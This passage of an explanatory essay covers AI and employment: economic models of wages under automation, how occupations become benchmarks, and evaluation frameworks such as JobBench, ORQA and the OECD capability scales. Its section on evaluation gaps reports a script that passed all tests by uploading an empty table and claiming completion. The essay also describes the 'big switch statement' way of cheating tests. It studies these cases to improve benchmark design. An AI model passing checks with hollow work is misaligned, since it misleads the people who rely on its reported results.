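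Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, also used horses to criticise output per worker, a common measure of productivity. If a farm replaces horses with tractors and brings in the same harvest, the harvest per horse rises, and it rises fastest just before the last horse leaves. Rising output per worker is therefore poor evidence that employers need workers.

One reply, which Nilsson attributes to the robotics engineer James Albus, is that the world has plenty of work to do because so many people lack things they need. Simon wrote in a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books that the economic problems of the time were problems of scarcity. He also pointed out that unemployment was below 4 percent after half a century of rapid technical progress. But unmet needs create jobs for people only if people are the cheapest way to meet them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee observe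 that demand for transport grew enormously in the 20th century without creating more work for horses.

A better reply is that people, unlike horses, can move to new tasks, which is why most people no longer farm. But Nilsson's first premise was that machines will be able to move to new tasks too. *Will we ever run out of new jobs?* argues that this will happen once AI learns unfamiliar tasks as quickly, well and cheaply as people do.

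People can also own machines, vote and revolt. Brynjolfsson and McAfee give Alaska as an example of shared ownership. A state fund there invests part of the oil revenue, and it paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. Such payments address the worry about income but would not create any jobs.

### Which tasks go to machines

Economists now usually study these questions with task-based models, which treat production as a long list of tasks and work out whether people or capital will do each one. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, use a simple rule. If a machine can do a task at all, a firm gives it to the machine when

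cost of capital per unit of the task < hourly wage ÷ units a person completes per hour.

Suppose the wage is $30 an hour and a machine can do either of two tasks for $10 per unit. A person completes two units of the first task an hour, which costs $15 per unit in wages, so the firm automates it. A person completes six units of the second task an hour, at $5 each, so the firm keeps a person on it. If automation pushes the wage down to $18, human work on the first task costs $9 per unit, and automating it no longer saves money.

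In the model, automation makes labour cheaper, which discourages more automation and encourages inventors to create new tasks for people. This feedback can keep automation and new tasks in a stable balance, with wages growing along with the economy. But if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, firms automate everything.

Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, explains how wages could rise for a long time and then collapse. Computers hurt people when they take over their jobs but help them by doing other jobs in the same economy. When computers are expensive, they do only a few jobs, and wages rise with output. Once computers do most jobs, wages fall nearly as fast as computer prices. If those prices halve every two years, a wage of $100 a day falls to about $3 in ten years.

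In Hanson's model, with conservative numbers, economic growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent. People who own part of the capital can get much richer while their wages fall below subsistence. Wages can keep rising only if people's advantage over computers grows without limit as jobs become more suited to people, or if owners of capital want services that only people can provide.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity and model machines that can do more complex tasks over time. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks that people can do, but they collapse if human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it. Human-level AI in Nilsson's sense would reach that maximum.

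### Work when computing power can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AGI can do every kind of work, including physical work, given enough computing power, and that computing power is limited at any moment but grows without end. Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing. If it doesn't, its value rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at the same level while everything else grows.

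The economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work, because the number of people is roughly fixed and any essential tasks left to them would hold back growth. This is consistent with comparative advantage, which does not require AI to leave some essential tasks to people. A very large producer can trade without specialising. It can make everything, and its costs then set the relative prices that everyone else faces.

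Once compute does all the bottleneck work, a worker's wage equals the value of the compute needed to replace them. Suppose a unit of compute produces $2 of output an hour and replacing a worker takes 30 units, so the wage is $60 an hour. An economy with 100 workers and 1,000 units of compute produces $8,000 an hour, of which $6,000 goes to wages. With 297,000 units of compute, it produces $600,000 an hour, and wages still total $6,000. The share of output paid in wages falls from 75 percent to 1 percent, which is the outcome of Nilsson's accounting step, but no one's wage falls.

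Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. The world's computers can perform about 10^21, equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains, for a population of more than eight billion. The long-run estimate for computers is 10^54, which would reduce labour's share of income to almost nothing. However, an AI that checks invoices need not use as much computing power as an accountant's brain, so these figures are a poor guide to how soon machines could match a given worker.

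People doing supplementary work can keep their jobs, but they earn less than it would cost to automate that work. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo argues most human work will never be worth automating. Restrepo's paper is more cautious, calling it an "intriguing possibility" that this will be true of much of today's work.

The models disagree about wages mainly because they make different assumptions about what stays scarce:

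| Model | Important assumption | Wages in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | New tasks for people keep up with automation | Grow with the economy |
| Ray and Mookherjee | People stay productive in some essential occupations | Can grow without limit |
| Korinek and Suh | Machines reach the most complex human task | Collapse |
| Hanson | Computers keep getting cheaper and can do any job | Fall with computer prices |
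| Restrepo | Only compute and human skill are scarce | Settle at the value of the compute that people save |

Hanson and Restrepo both cap the wage at the cost of a machine, but wages collapse in Hanson's model and level off in Restrepo's. Hanson's economy also needs ordinary capital, such as factories and roads, whose cost does not fall, so each computer and each worker adds less to output as computers multiply. Restrepo counts energy and the machines that computers control as part of compute. Compute can therefore produce everything that growth requires, and a unit of it keeps its value however much there is.

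### Would workers be better off?

Restrepo also proves that total wages with AGI are at least as high as they were before it. Suppose 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way. With constant returns to scale, they would earn their old wages there. If those wages were higher than what the workers added to the AGI economy, moving them would increase total output, and a competitive economy would already have moved them. So their new wages must be at least as high as their old ones.

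The proof fails if production needs any scarce input besides compute and skill. For example, farmers in the zone would have to pay for land, and an AGI economy might bid up its price. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of such inputs, and that people also own the land. Total income from wages and land would still rise, but that would do little to help workers who rent.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are less confident that workers would benefit. They note that Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, and that moving from today's partial automation to full automation might be worse for workers. Extreme inequality could also give the owners of AI enough political power that workers no longer receive what their work is worth. This seems the more serious objection, since Restrepo's whole argument assumes competitive pay.

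In Restrepo's model, wages during the transition depend on what limits automation. If compute stays scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise. If compute is plentiful and AI's abilities are the limit, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it, and workers take a sudden pay cut when their last remaining task becomes automatable. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, because some tasks need far more computing than others. They cite Svanberg and colleagues' estimate that human labour would stay cost-effective in computer vision tasks for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

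Other papers question whether machines can do all of the bottleneck work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical tasks that are very hard to automate. If compute eventually stops growing, a high but finite cost of automation can keep people in these jobs. If compute grows forever, it will overcome any finite cost, and people are sure of a role only if at least one essential physical task is impossible, not just expensive, to automate.

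*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people "will indeed be missed" because someone has to check what machines produce. On this view, the cost of human verification limits growth, and people move into setting goals, checking results and accepting liability. Human review is a large part of the cost of using AI today. But under Restrepo's assumptions, machines can do the checking too. People may be needed for longer to accept liability, because better machines do not remove a legal requirement for a responsible person.

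### Customers who want a person

Some customers want a person to do the work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider this the strongest reason to think human labour will survive, and mention plays, sport, teaching, and bars whose regulars come for the company. Horses have similar but smaller protection because horse racing requires them.

Restrepo thinks enough computing could make up for the lack of a therapist's human touch, even though that touch may be hard to replace. An AI therapist could know a patient perfectly, never get tired and be available at any hour. Few parents would refuse a sick child better medical care because a machine provided it. This argument is persuasive where the customer mainly wants a result, but much less so for sport, where Thompson and colleagues point out that human struggle and achievement are part of what fans pay for. People still watch human chess players decades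 after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion.

Even a small amount of this demand could support high wages. In one version of Hanson's model, work that only people can do receives 5 percent of output, compared with 25 percent for all labour before machine intelligence. Wages would fall to a fifth of their earlier level relative to output per person, but the economy would double in size every 27 months, so wages would return to their old level in about five and a half years and keep rising. This requires customers to keep spending the same proportion of their growing incomes on human services. If they spend only a fixed amount, as they might if they want only one human therapist, wages would not recover.

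## Turning an occupation into a test

The arguments about cost and wages all depend on what machines can do. In MIRI's 2013 post, Muehlhauser proposed testing this with a vocational exam for each job on an agreed list. His example was the US commercial driver's licence, which requires a written exam and a driving exam.

Most occupations have no such exam, so researchers who want to test machines have to build one. They choose an occupation, list its tasks, pick some of them, write instructions and supply files for each, and decide what counts as a pass. Every step leaves out part of the job. Paralegal work, one of the 22 occupations on Nilsson's list, illustrates this.

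### A test for paralegals

The United States had 376,200 paralegals and legal assistants in 2024, with median pay of $61,010 a year, according to O\*NET OnLine's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*. The entry combines several jobs, including immigration, litigation and real estate paralegals. A test based on litigation work would therefore reveal little about whether an AI could do a real estate paralegal's work.

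O\*NET lists 14 tasks for paralegals. Five mainly involve turning documents into other documents: drafting affidavits and letters, preparing and reviewing contracts and pleadings, investigating the facts and law of a case, analysing statutes and decisions, and summarising records. These are the easiest to put in a test. Other tasks, such as meeting clients, calling witnesses and directing the work of the office, depend on people, and one involves listing the property in an estate. The list also leaves out client billing, which Purdue Global, an online university, notes that paralegals at small firms usually help with.

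The designer then has to decide how many test items each task should get. The table shows 2022 O\*NET ratings for four of the tasks, taken from the Voorhees Center's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*. The last two columns give each task's share of the test if the designer weights tasks by how often paralegals do them or by how important they are. Here, "daily" counts as 250 times a year, "more than weekly" as 100, "more than monthly" as 25 and "more than yearly" as 5.

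| Task | How often | Importance (out of 100) | Share by frequency | Share by importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare legal documents | Daily | 84 | 66% | 26% |
| Meet with clients and other professionals | More than weekly | 77 | 26% | 24% |
| Investigate facts and law | More than monthly | 78 | 7% | 25% |
| Prepare for trial | More than yearly | 79 | 1% | 25% |

Weighting tasks by frequency almost removes trial preparation from the test, although paralegals rate it as more important than meeting clients. Neither rule accounts for how long a task takes, and preparing for one trial can take weeks. Under both rules, meetings should make up about a quarter of the test. They are the hardest of the four tasks to turn into a folder of files, but a test without them would measure a different job.

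Suppose one test item is to summarise a client's medical records for an injury case. The machine gets a folder of records, a template and instructions to write a two-page chronology with a page reference for each event. O\*NET's description of the task begins with requesting the records, but here someone has already obtained them and left out the irrelevant ones. The instructions also replace knowledge of the firm, such as which lawyer wants which format and whom to call about a missing hospital bill. On the other hand, the machine usually can't ask the lawyer what an unclear instruction means, as a paralegal could.

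Turning an occupation into a test also removes the interruptions. In O\*NET's survey, 73 percent of paralegals reported talking on the phone every day, and 75 percent reported daily face-to-face discussions. Most said that working with a group or team was extremely important. Having a machine write a chronology in an undisturbed hour doesn't test whether it can keep six cases in order while clients call about four of them.

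The last step is to set the pass standard. The designer could compare the chronology with a professional's, check it against a list of required facts, or ask a lawyer whether they would use it. These methods can give different results. A chronology that has 39 of 40 events right but omits the one that determines the filing deadline would score 97.5 percent on a simple checklist, even though a lawyer would be right to reject it.

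### What graders leave unchecked

In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) propose that designers publish a one-page record of these choices. The record lists the kind of work the test represents, the conditions under which the machine does it, what the machine must deliver, and which parts of that the graders check. To classify the kind of work, Hua and colleagues grouped O\*NET's task descriptions into 18 activities that recur across occupations, such as analysis, record-keeping, advising and troubleshooting.

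The record is most useful for comparing what the machine must deliver with what the graders check. Hua and colleagues call it an evaluation gap when the instructions or the benchmark's own claims require something that nobody checks. The designer should then add a check or claim less. If an unchecked requirement comes only from how the work continues in a real office, the score is still valid for what the benchmark set out to measure.

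In one GDPval task, the model has to create a tool for assessing the risk of giving grants to different applicants. A real agency would also need someone to approve and archive the tool, but the task doesn't include those steps. The instructions require the tool to work for every type of applicant, but the published scoring list doesn't include this requirement.

Hua and colleagues also read the test code for all 25 public integration tasks in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. In 13 of them, a program could get some of the source data wrong and still pass. One task was to archive old support tickets. A script passed all 14 tests for this task without ever opening the ticketing system. It uploaded an empty table with column headings and reported that it had archived nothing.

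The auditors ran faulty scripts for two of the 13 tasks and judged the other 11 from the code. The audit therefore shows that wrong work could pass, but not how often agents have passed with wrong work. In the second task they ran, adding one check caught all three faulty scripts without rejecting the correct one, so at least some of these gaps are easy to fix.

### What hiring research offers

Employers have long had a similar problem, because they must choose between applicants before seeing them do the job. Psychologists who study hiring begin with a job analysis, a systematic description of a job's tasks and how important each one is. O\*NET's ratings are a job analysis on a national scale.

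They can use this to build a work sample test, in which applicants do a selection of actual tasks from the job under standard conditions. Experts in the occupation help design the scoring. The medical chronology would be a work sample, whereas a written exam on court procedure would test job knowledge.

How well a test predicts job performance is usually measured by a correlation, which is 0 if scores are unrelated to performance and 1 if they match it perfectly. According to Portland State University's *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, Roth, Bobko and McFarland pooled the research on work sample tests in 2005 and found a correlation of 0.26 with job performance, or 0.33 after correcting for the unreliability of performance ratings. The best-known earlier figure was 0.54, from Hunter and Hunter's *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (1984).

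If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.33 means that about 61 percent of people in the top half on the test are also in the top half at work. The figure would be 50 percent with no correlation and 68 percent with a correlation of 0.54.

The lower figure is more credible. Hunter and Hunter left no record of which studies they used, and an influential review from 1974 had included studies with serious flaws. Some compared only the best and worst thirds of workers, which exaggerates the correlation. In others, the people rating job performance already knew the test scores. Roth and his co-authors excluded both kinds of study. When they separately pooled six results from studies where the raters knew the scores, the average correlation was 0.69.

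Even so, 0.33 may be too low for applicants, because nearly all the results come from people who already had the job, and employers had presumably rejected many of those who would have done worst. Work samples also compare well with more general tests. In *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023) found an uncorrected correlation of only 0.16 between general cognitive ability and job performance in studies from this century.

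These figures are a reason for caution in treating a benchmark score as a measure of competence, since even a carefully built sample of real tasks predicts human performance only modestly. The correlation might be higher for AI models, because they vary far more than employed paralegals do. But a test can rank models correctly without showing whether the best of them could do the job.

### An exam for people, taken by a machine

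Hiring research also assumes that everyone who takes the test is human. In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a chapter in a 2021 OECD volume, Davis argues that this makes human exams unreliable as tests of AI, because examiners leave out the abilities that all candidates share. For example, examiners don't test whether a paralegal knows that a dead client can't sign an affidavit. A person who passes the exam will almost certainly know this, but a machine that passes might not.

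Another of these abilities is knowing when to stop and check. A paralegal who is unsure of a filing deadline should say so and look it up, but answering "I don't know" on an exam earns no marks.

Davis adds that questions that are hard for people may be easy for machines, and vice versa, so an examiner's grading of difficulty no longer means much. Small changes in wording that people would not notice can also change a machine's answer. Finally, machines sometimes make bizarre mistakes too rare to show up in a test. If a system makes a disastrous error in one job out of 200, a 20-item test has a 90 percent chance of missing it.

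A machine can also pass a test in a way the examiner never considered. Davis describes a collection of sentence pairs in which programs had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Programs did well, and researchers took this as progress in understanding logic. It later turned out that a program could often find the answer without reading the first sentence, because the people who wrote the contradictions had often just added a "not".

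Many of Davis's examples involve GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and current models no longer make most of those mistakes. But the objection doesn't depend on them, since the empty table that passed 14 tests is a recent case. It's easy to see why the tests didn't check for this, because few employees would submit an empty table as finished work. The objection applies somewhat less to work samples than to written exams, because doing a task with real files uses more of the abilities that examiners take for granted. But tests built from tidy, self-contained tasks lose much of this advantage.

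Something close to Muehlhauser's vocational exams now exists for office work. In *Self-building benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) had AI models write practical exams for O\*NET tasks in business, computing and management. For each task, the model wrote an overview, instructions for the candidate, test materials, rules for submitting answers, an answer key and a program to score the results. If the program gave the answer key a score below 99 percent, the model had to rewrite both the key and the program. The researchers discarded the exam after three failures.

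Only 149 of the 2,058 core tasks (7 percent) were suitable for a text-only exam. The leading models' median scores on these tasks ranged from 65 to 79 percent. Models released in 2024 averaged 40.5 percent and those released in 2025 averaged 66 percent, so the exams can at least detect progress. They are weaker evidence that a model can do the work. Checking the answer key against the scoring program shows that the two agree, but if the model that wrote them misunderstood a tax rule, both could be wrong in the same way.

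### Choosing tasks by pay, preference or published rules

OpenAI chose the occupations for GDPval mainly by their workers' total wages. In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) object that this treats workers as people to replace, and they chose tasks that workers say they want to hand over. They started from a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated how much they wanted the duties of their own occupations automated, and kept occupations with an average rating above 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. They selected 35 of these, giving priority to those with the largest total wages, and wrote 130 tasks.

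GDPval and JobBench can set different tasks for the same occupation. In a GDPval task for reporters, the agent receives a packet of sources and must produce an edited article. Reporters in the survey wanted help with fact-checking most, so the JobBench task requires the agent to compare water-quality data and official guidance across several years, find the communities at highest risk and prepare material for publication.

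JobBench is much harder as a result. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9 percent on the main set of 65 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came second with 42.7 percent. Scores were 26 to 31 points higher on the other 65 tasks, which need no web search and have fewer conflicting sources. Scores also depended on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and a procedure for working. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.9 percent with one scaffold and 30.6 percent with another.

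Each task has about 36 yes-or-no criteria, which Li and colleagues arranged in chains. An agent gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it, and its task score is the weighted share of chains it passes. A score of 45.9 percent therefore doesn't mean that the agent finished 45.9 percent of the tasks. An agent that meets each criterion 80 percent of the time would pass a chain of three only 51 percent of the time, assuming its errors are independent. The rule makes sense for fact-checking, where a correct conclusion from the wrong figures is of little use, but it makes the scores look low next to those from tests that give partial credit.

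Li and colleagues kept a task only if several agents, over repeated attempts, had together passed more than 90 percent of its chains. This filter removes impossible tasks and faulty criteria, but it also raises scores by removing work that is entirely beyond current agents.

The tasks workers want to give away aren't a fair sample of the job either. A paralegal might want to hand off work on medical records but keep working with clients. JobBench can therefore show whether agents are useful to workers, but not what fraction of a job agents could do. Li and colleagues strongly advise against using it to decide whether AI can replace anyone.

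Both GDPval and JobBench need experts, which makes it expensive to cover hundreds of occupations. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) instead generates questions from texts published by regulators, licensing boards and professional bodies. For each occupation, its system searches a list of approved websites, extracts a passage and turns it into a multiple-choice question with six options. One question for veterinarians is about the permitted concentration of anaesthetic gas in the air, which is 2 parts per million over an hour. The set has 480 questions for 116 occupations, including manual ones such as sheet metal worker.

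Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of 15 models, at 62.4 percent, followed by GPT-5.4 at 60.3 percent. When the models had to answer in their own words, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.1 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 54.2 percent. The best models correctly answered nearly 80 percent of the questions for healthcare practitioners, but only 36 to 43 percent of those for office and administrative staff. One would expect the opposite if jobs that take people longer to train for were also harder for machines.

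The results for single occupations are much less reliable because each occupation has only about four questions. GPT-5.4 scored zero for actuaries, sheet metal workers, and fish and game wardens, but a model with a 60 percent chance of answering each question correctly would miss all four by chance in about 2.6 percent of occupations, or three of the 116.

ORQA also tests memory, since the models could not look anything up. A vet who forgets the gas limit can check it in a minute, and a model with web access could do the same. Still, ORQA and GDPval rank the models tested on both in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.90), so a cheap quiz may be good enough for choosing between models. It can't replace the work sample as evidence that a model can do the job, because a model could state every regulation in the occupation correctly and still be unable to apply one to a messy case.

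### How much work the tests cover

In October 2026, Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that 29 selected benchmarks covered 924 of O\*NET's 18,797 tasks, or about 5 percent. An AI model sorted the benchmarks and could match each test item to several O\*NET tasks. A task counts as covered if at least five items match it, and an occupation counts as covered if it has at least one covered task. By that measure, 208 of 923 occupations, or 23 percent, are covered. Those 208 have an average of between four and five covered tasks out of about 20, so most of their tasks are uncovered.

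Mercor also estimates that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. The company sells evaluation work to AI developers, so it benefits if they want to fill these gaps. The map includes Mercor's own APEX benchmarks, among them APEX-SWE.

Mercor acknowledges that its list of benchmarks is incomplete, which makes coverage look lower than it is. It also left out tests on which the best models already score very high, and limited the number of benchmarks for each family of occupations so that software would not dominate. But the five-item threshold is low, since five items about contracts are hardly enough to test contract drafting.

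Coverage is uneven even among similar jobs. The benchmarks cover many of lawyers' tasks but almost none of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks, although AI could plausibly help with both. Computing is the best-covered job family, with 29 of 36 occupations covered, compared with 12 of 89 for healthcare practitioners.

An earlier study, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026), used a wider selection, matching 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, to US occupations. The tasks were overwhelmingly concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employs 7.6 percent of US workers. Management accounted for 1.4 percent of the tasks and legal work for 0.3 percent, although people do most of the work in both fields on computers. Wang and colleagues think researchers prefer work with clear instructions and answers that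 are easy to check, a description that fits programming well and management badly.

Five of the seven legal occupations count as covered on Mercor's map, despite the small share of legal examples that Wang and colleagues found. They counted the examples in each field, whereas a few suitable items are enough to put an occupation on Mercor's map. Mercor also caps the number of benchmarks per family, which gives smaller fields more room.

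Wang and colleagues also sorted the examples by activity. Most involve getting information or working with computers, which together make up about 5 percent of US employment when weighted by their importance in each job. Few involve dealing with other people, although most jobs require it. Client meetings, which are hard to include in a paralegal test, are therefore largely missing from tests of other occupations too.

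## Testing abilities and the capacity to learn a job

Employers often hire people who have never done the work. A new paralegal may never have written a chronology of medical records, but someone who reads carefully, remembers instructions and asks when something is unclear can learn to. An evaluator could test abilities like these without building a separate test for each of the more than 18,000 tasks in O\*NET.

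Nilsson wanted researchers to build human-level AI on the same principle. In a passage of the 2005 article that Adams and colleagues quote, he argued for automating work with "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than with special-purpose programs. Such a system's built-in capabilities would be "minimal, although extensive". This description fits a new employee fairly well. The employee knows almost nothing about the job but already has language, memory, perception and the ability to improve through practice.

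A system that can be taught a job also has practical advantages. With one program per job, engineers would need 923 programs to cover the occupations in O\*NET, and another for each new occupation. A teachable system would need only the training a person gets. It would also avoid much of the development cost that made an ingredient-checking camera a bad investment for a bakery with five bakers.

But teachable systems make the employment test harder to score. Suppose a machine could learn any job in a week but has not yet learned one. It would fail a test of paralegal work on its first morning, and it would fail every other job in the same way. Under Nilsson's amendment, which counts the capability to automate a job, the machine seems to deserve credit for all of them. An examiner who accepts this has to test learning as well as performance.

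### A roadmap that begins in preschool

In October 2009, researchers met at the University of Tennessee to plan a route to Nilsson's goal, and Adams and colleagues published the resulting roadmap in 2012. They took 12 requirements for a general system from earlier work by the AI researchers Laird and Wray. One is that the system must take on new tasks without being reprogrammed. Laird and Wray had asked for a fixed structure for all tasks, but Adams and colleagues allowed a system to reorganise itself completely as it develops, as long as a programmer does not do it. Another requirement is that the system learns incrementally while it works.

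The roadmap's test scenarios roughly follow a child's development. In one, the system learns a range of video games, including some its developers have never seen, using only the picture, the sound and the controller. In another, a robot or a simulated child attends a preschool with building blocks, conversation and ball games. Later scenarios include working through a primary school's reading curriculum, attending a real high-school class as a virtual student, and taking the coffee test. Human-level AI, as Nilsson defined it, is at the far corner of the map.

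Some of the proposed tasks measure how well a system learns. For example, a teacher shows the preschool system how to build a pyramid of blocks, and the examiner checks whether the system learns faster when the teacher also explains what to do. Other tasks test abilities that job descriptions rarely mention. In one, Ben moves a ball to a different box while Sam is out of the room, and the system has to say where Sam will look for it.

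To keep the tests broad, the workshop listed 14 areas of competence, including memory, planning, communication, emotion and learning. Adams and colleagues suggest that a system that does well in a quarter of these areas, across several scenarios, would be interesting progress. Half would be very substantial progress, and with 90 percent the builders could claim to be almost there. By this count, a system that did well in every area except learning would be almost there, with 13 of the 14 areas, or 93 percent, even though it could not do what Nilsson wanted most. Adams and colleagues concede that their list gives no precise measure of progress.

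They also consider a way to cheat that they call the "big switch statement", where a developer writes a narrow program for each task and adds a switch that selects the right one. They answer that many of the tasks test learning, so the programs behind the switch would have to be able to learn. This answer works only if examiners set tasks that developers could not have prepared for, as in the scenario with unseen video games.

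### From benchmarks to abilities to occupations

In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, the computer scientist Hernández-Orallo argues that success at one task is a poor guide to what else a machine can do. Computers became better than people at chess in the late 1990s, but took about 20 more years to reach human level at the board game Go, and did so by a completely different method. He therefore prefers to evaluate abilities, the capacities that let someone acquire skills. Programming in Python is a skill, and logical reasoning is one of the abilities a person needs to learn it.

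Hernández-Orallo and the philosopher Karina Vold drew up a list of 14 abilities from human psychology, research on animals, the main fields of AI and the roadmap's areas of competence. They listed two abilities separately if a person, animal or machine could conceivably master one and fail at the other. The table groups the abilities by what they deal with.

| Dealing with | Abilities |
|---|---|
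| People | Communication; emotion and self-control; understanding other minds; metacognition, or judging one's own knowledge and chances of success |
| Ideas | Memory; attention and search; planning; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; quantitative and logical reasoning |
| Things | Perceiving and handling objects; vision; hearing; navigation |

Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, used these abilities to connect 328 AI benchmarks with 59 work tasks in 119 occupations. Their method has four steps:

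1. Surveys of workers and O\*NET data give each task an intensity between 0 and 1 in each occupation, based on how much time it takes or how important it is.
2. Six annotators mark which abilities each task cannot do without. A link counts if at least two of them mark it.
3. AI specialists do the same for the benchmarks. Each ability then receives a share of AI research activity, based on how many papers, news stories and blog posts concern the benchmarks that need it.
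4. For each occupation, the researchers multiply each ability's share of the work by its share of research activity, and add up the results.

Suppose a clerk has only two tasks, writing letters with an intensity of 0.8 and calculating costs with an intensity of 0.4. In the annotators' table, writing letters needs comprehension and communication, while calculating costs needs quantitative reasoning. The three abilities therefore get 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, or 40, 40 and 20 percent of the total. (The full method also averages similar tasks first, so that an activity does not count more just because the surveys asked about it several times.)

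Now suppose there are four benchmarks. A reading test, which needs comprehension, has 40 documents about it. A chatbot contest, which needs comprehension and communication, has 10. A mathematics test, which needs quantitative reasoning, has 20. A robot delivery contest, which needs navigation and object handling, has 10. Comprehension therefore gets 50 documents, quantitative reasoning gets 20, and communication, navigation and object handling get 10 each.

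| Ability | Share of the clerk's work | Share of research activity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and expression | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Communication | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Navigation | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Perceiving and handling objects | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The clerk's score is 0.28. Someone who only carries heavy loads needs navigation, object handling and attention in equal parts, and would score about 0.07. The scores have no meaning by themselves, so Tolan and colleagues use them only to rank occupations.

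In the real data, doctors, schoolteachers and electrical engineers ranked high, while cleaners, waiters and drivers ranked low. Higher-paid occupations generally scored higher. Most of the exposure came through abilities that deal with ideas, and researchers had done almost nothing on social interaction or metacognition. Tolan and colleagues think AI will more often help doctors and teachers than take over their work, and they do not read a high score as a forecast that machines will replace people.

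A high score does not even show that AI is good at the abilities in question, because the method measures how much attention tests get, not how well AI does on them. If the number of documents about the reading test doubled, the clerk's score would rise from 0.28 to 0.31 without any program reading better. Tolan and colleagues also note that researchers lose interest in solved problems. An ability's weight could therefore fall because machines had mastered it.

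They counted documents because benchmark results are hard to combine. As Hernández-Orallo points out, nobody can sensibly average 90 percent on an image-recognition test, 72 percent on a language test and 570 points in Pac-Man. The results also usually come from different systems. Converting each result to a percentile of human performance would put them on a common scale, but that scale would depend on how much people's scores vary on each test.

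*Benchmarking the Future of Work* (Gulati, 2025) links progress on benchmarks, instead of research activity, to 52 human abilities from O\*NET and then to occupations. Benchmark progress is a more direct measure of what machines can do, and repeating the calculation as new results appear would show which occupations AI is approaching. But scores on different benchmarks are again hard to compare. A rise from 80 to 90 percent on one benchmark may take a bigger advance than a rise from 20 to 60 percent on another.

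### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. The indicators describe AI on nine scales, each with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and at level 5 AI can do everything the corresponding human ability involves. On the language scale, for example, a keyword search engine is at level 1 and a system that can score essays is at level 3. A level 5 system could learn any language from a little data and would keep learning for as long as it was in use.

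According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, about 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts developed the scales over five years, and another 25 researchers reviewed them. They used benchmark results when available and otherwise relied on expert judgement, as was often necessary for social interaction and creativity. The ratings in the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* describe the best systems of November 2024.

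| Scale | Level | Main weaknesses at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Invented facts and weak analytical reasoning |
| Social interaction | 2 | Limited grasp of social cues |
| Problem solving | 2 | Unreliable on problems stated in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | No real intentions or self-assessment |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Trouble evaluating its own knowledge |
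| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No step-by-step learning from experience |
| Vision | 3 | Trouble with large changes in lighting or objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Needs controlled, fairly tidy surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Unreliable at tasks with several steps |

These ratings are two years old and exclude the agents of 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to current systems. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026.

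The scales also have some inconsistencies. The OECD acknowledges that they place the ability to avoid inventing facts at level 3 for metacognition but level 5 for knowledge. The levels are ranks, so level 3 does not mean that AI is 60 percent of the way to human ability, and averaging the nine ratings would mean little.

The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine of its scales as a possible definition of human-level general intelligence. But it rates the best system in each field separately, and no single system had all nine ratings. Its example of level 3 creativity is AlphaZero, a program for board games, while language models were rated level 3 for language and robotic arms level 2 for manipulation. Nine specialised systems could each reach level 5 on a different scale, although the descriptions would make this difficult. Level 5 problem solving, for instance, includes resolving conflicts between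 people and explaining technical matters to them, which also takes language and social skill.

In a later paper, the OECD (2026) compared AI's position on the nine scales with what occupations require. This gives each occupation an "AI Capability Gap", which is small when AI's abilities are close to those the job needs. AI came closest to meeting the requirements of administrative work and routine information processing, and was furthest from meeting those of jobs that depend on judgement, understanding people and taking responsibility. According to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, the index of these gaps covers about 900 occupations, and the gap for office and administrative support has effectively closed.

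### A percentage score for AGI

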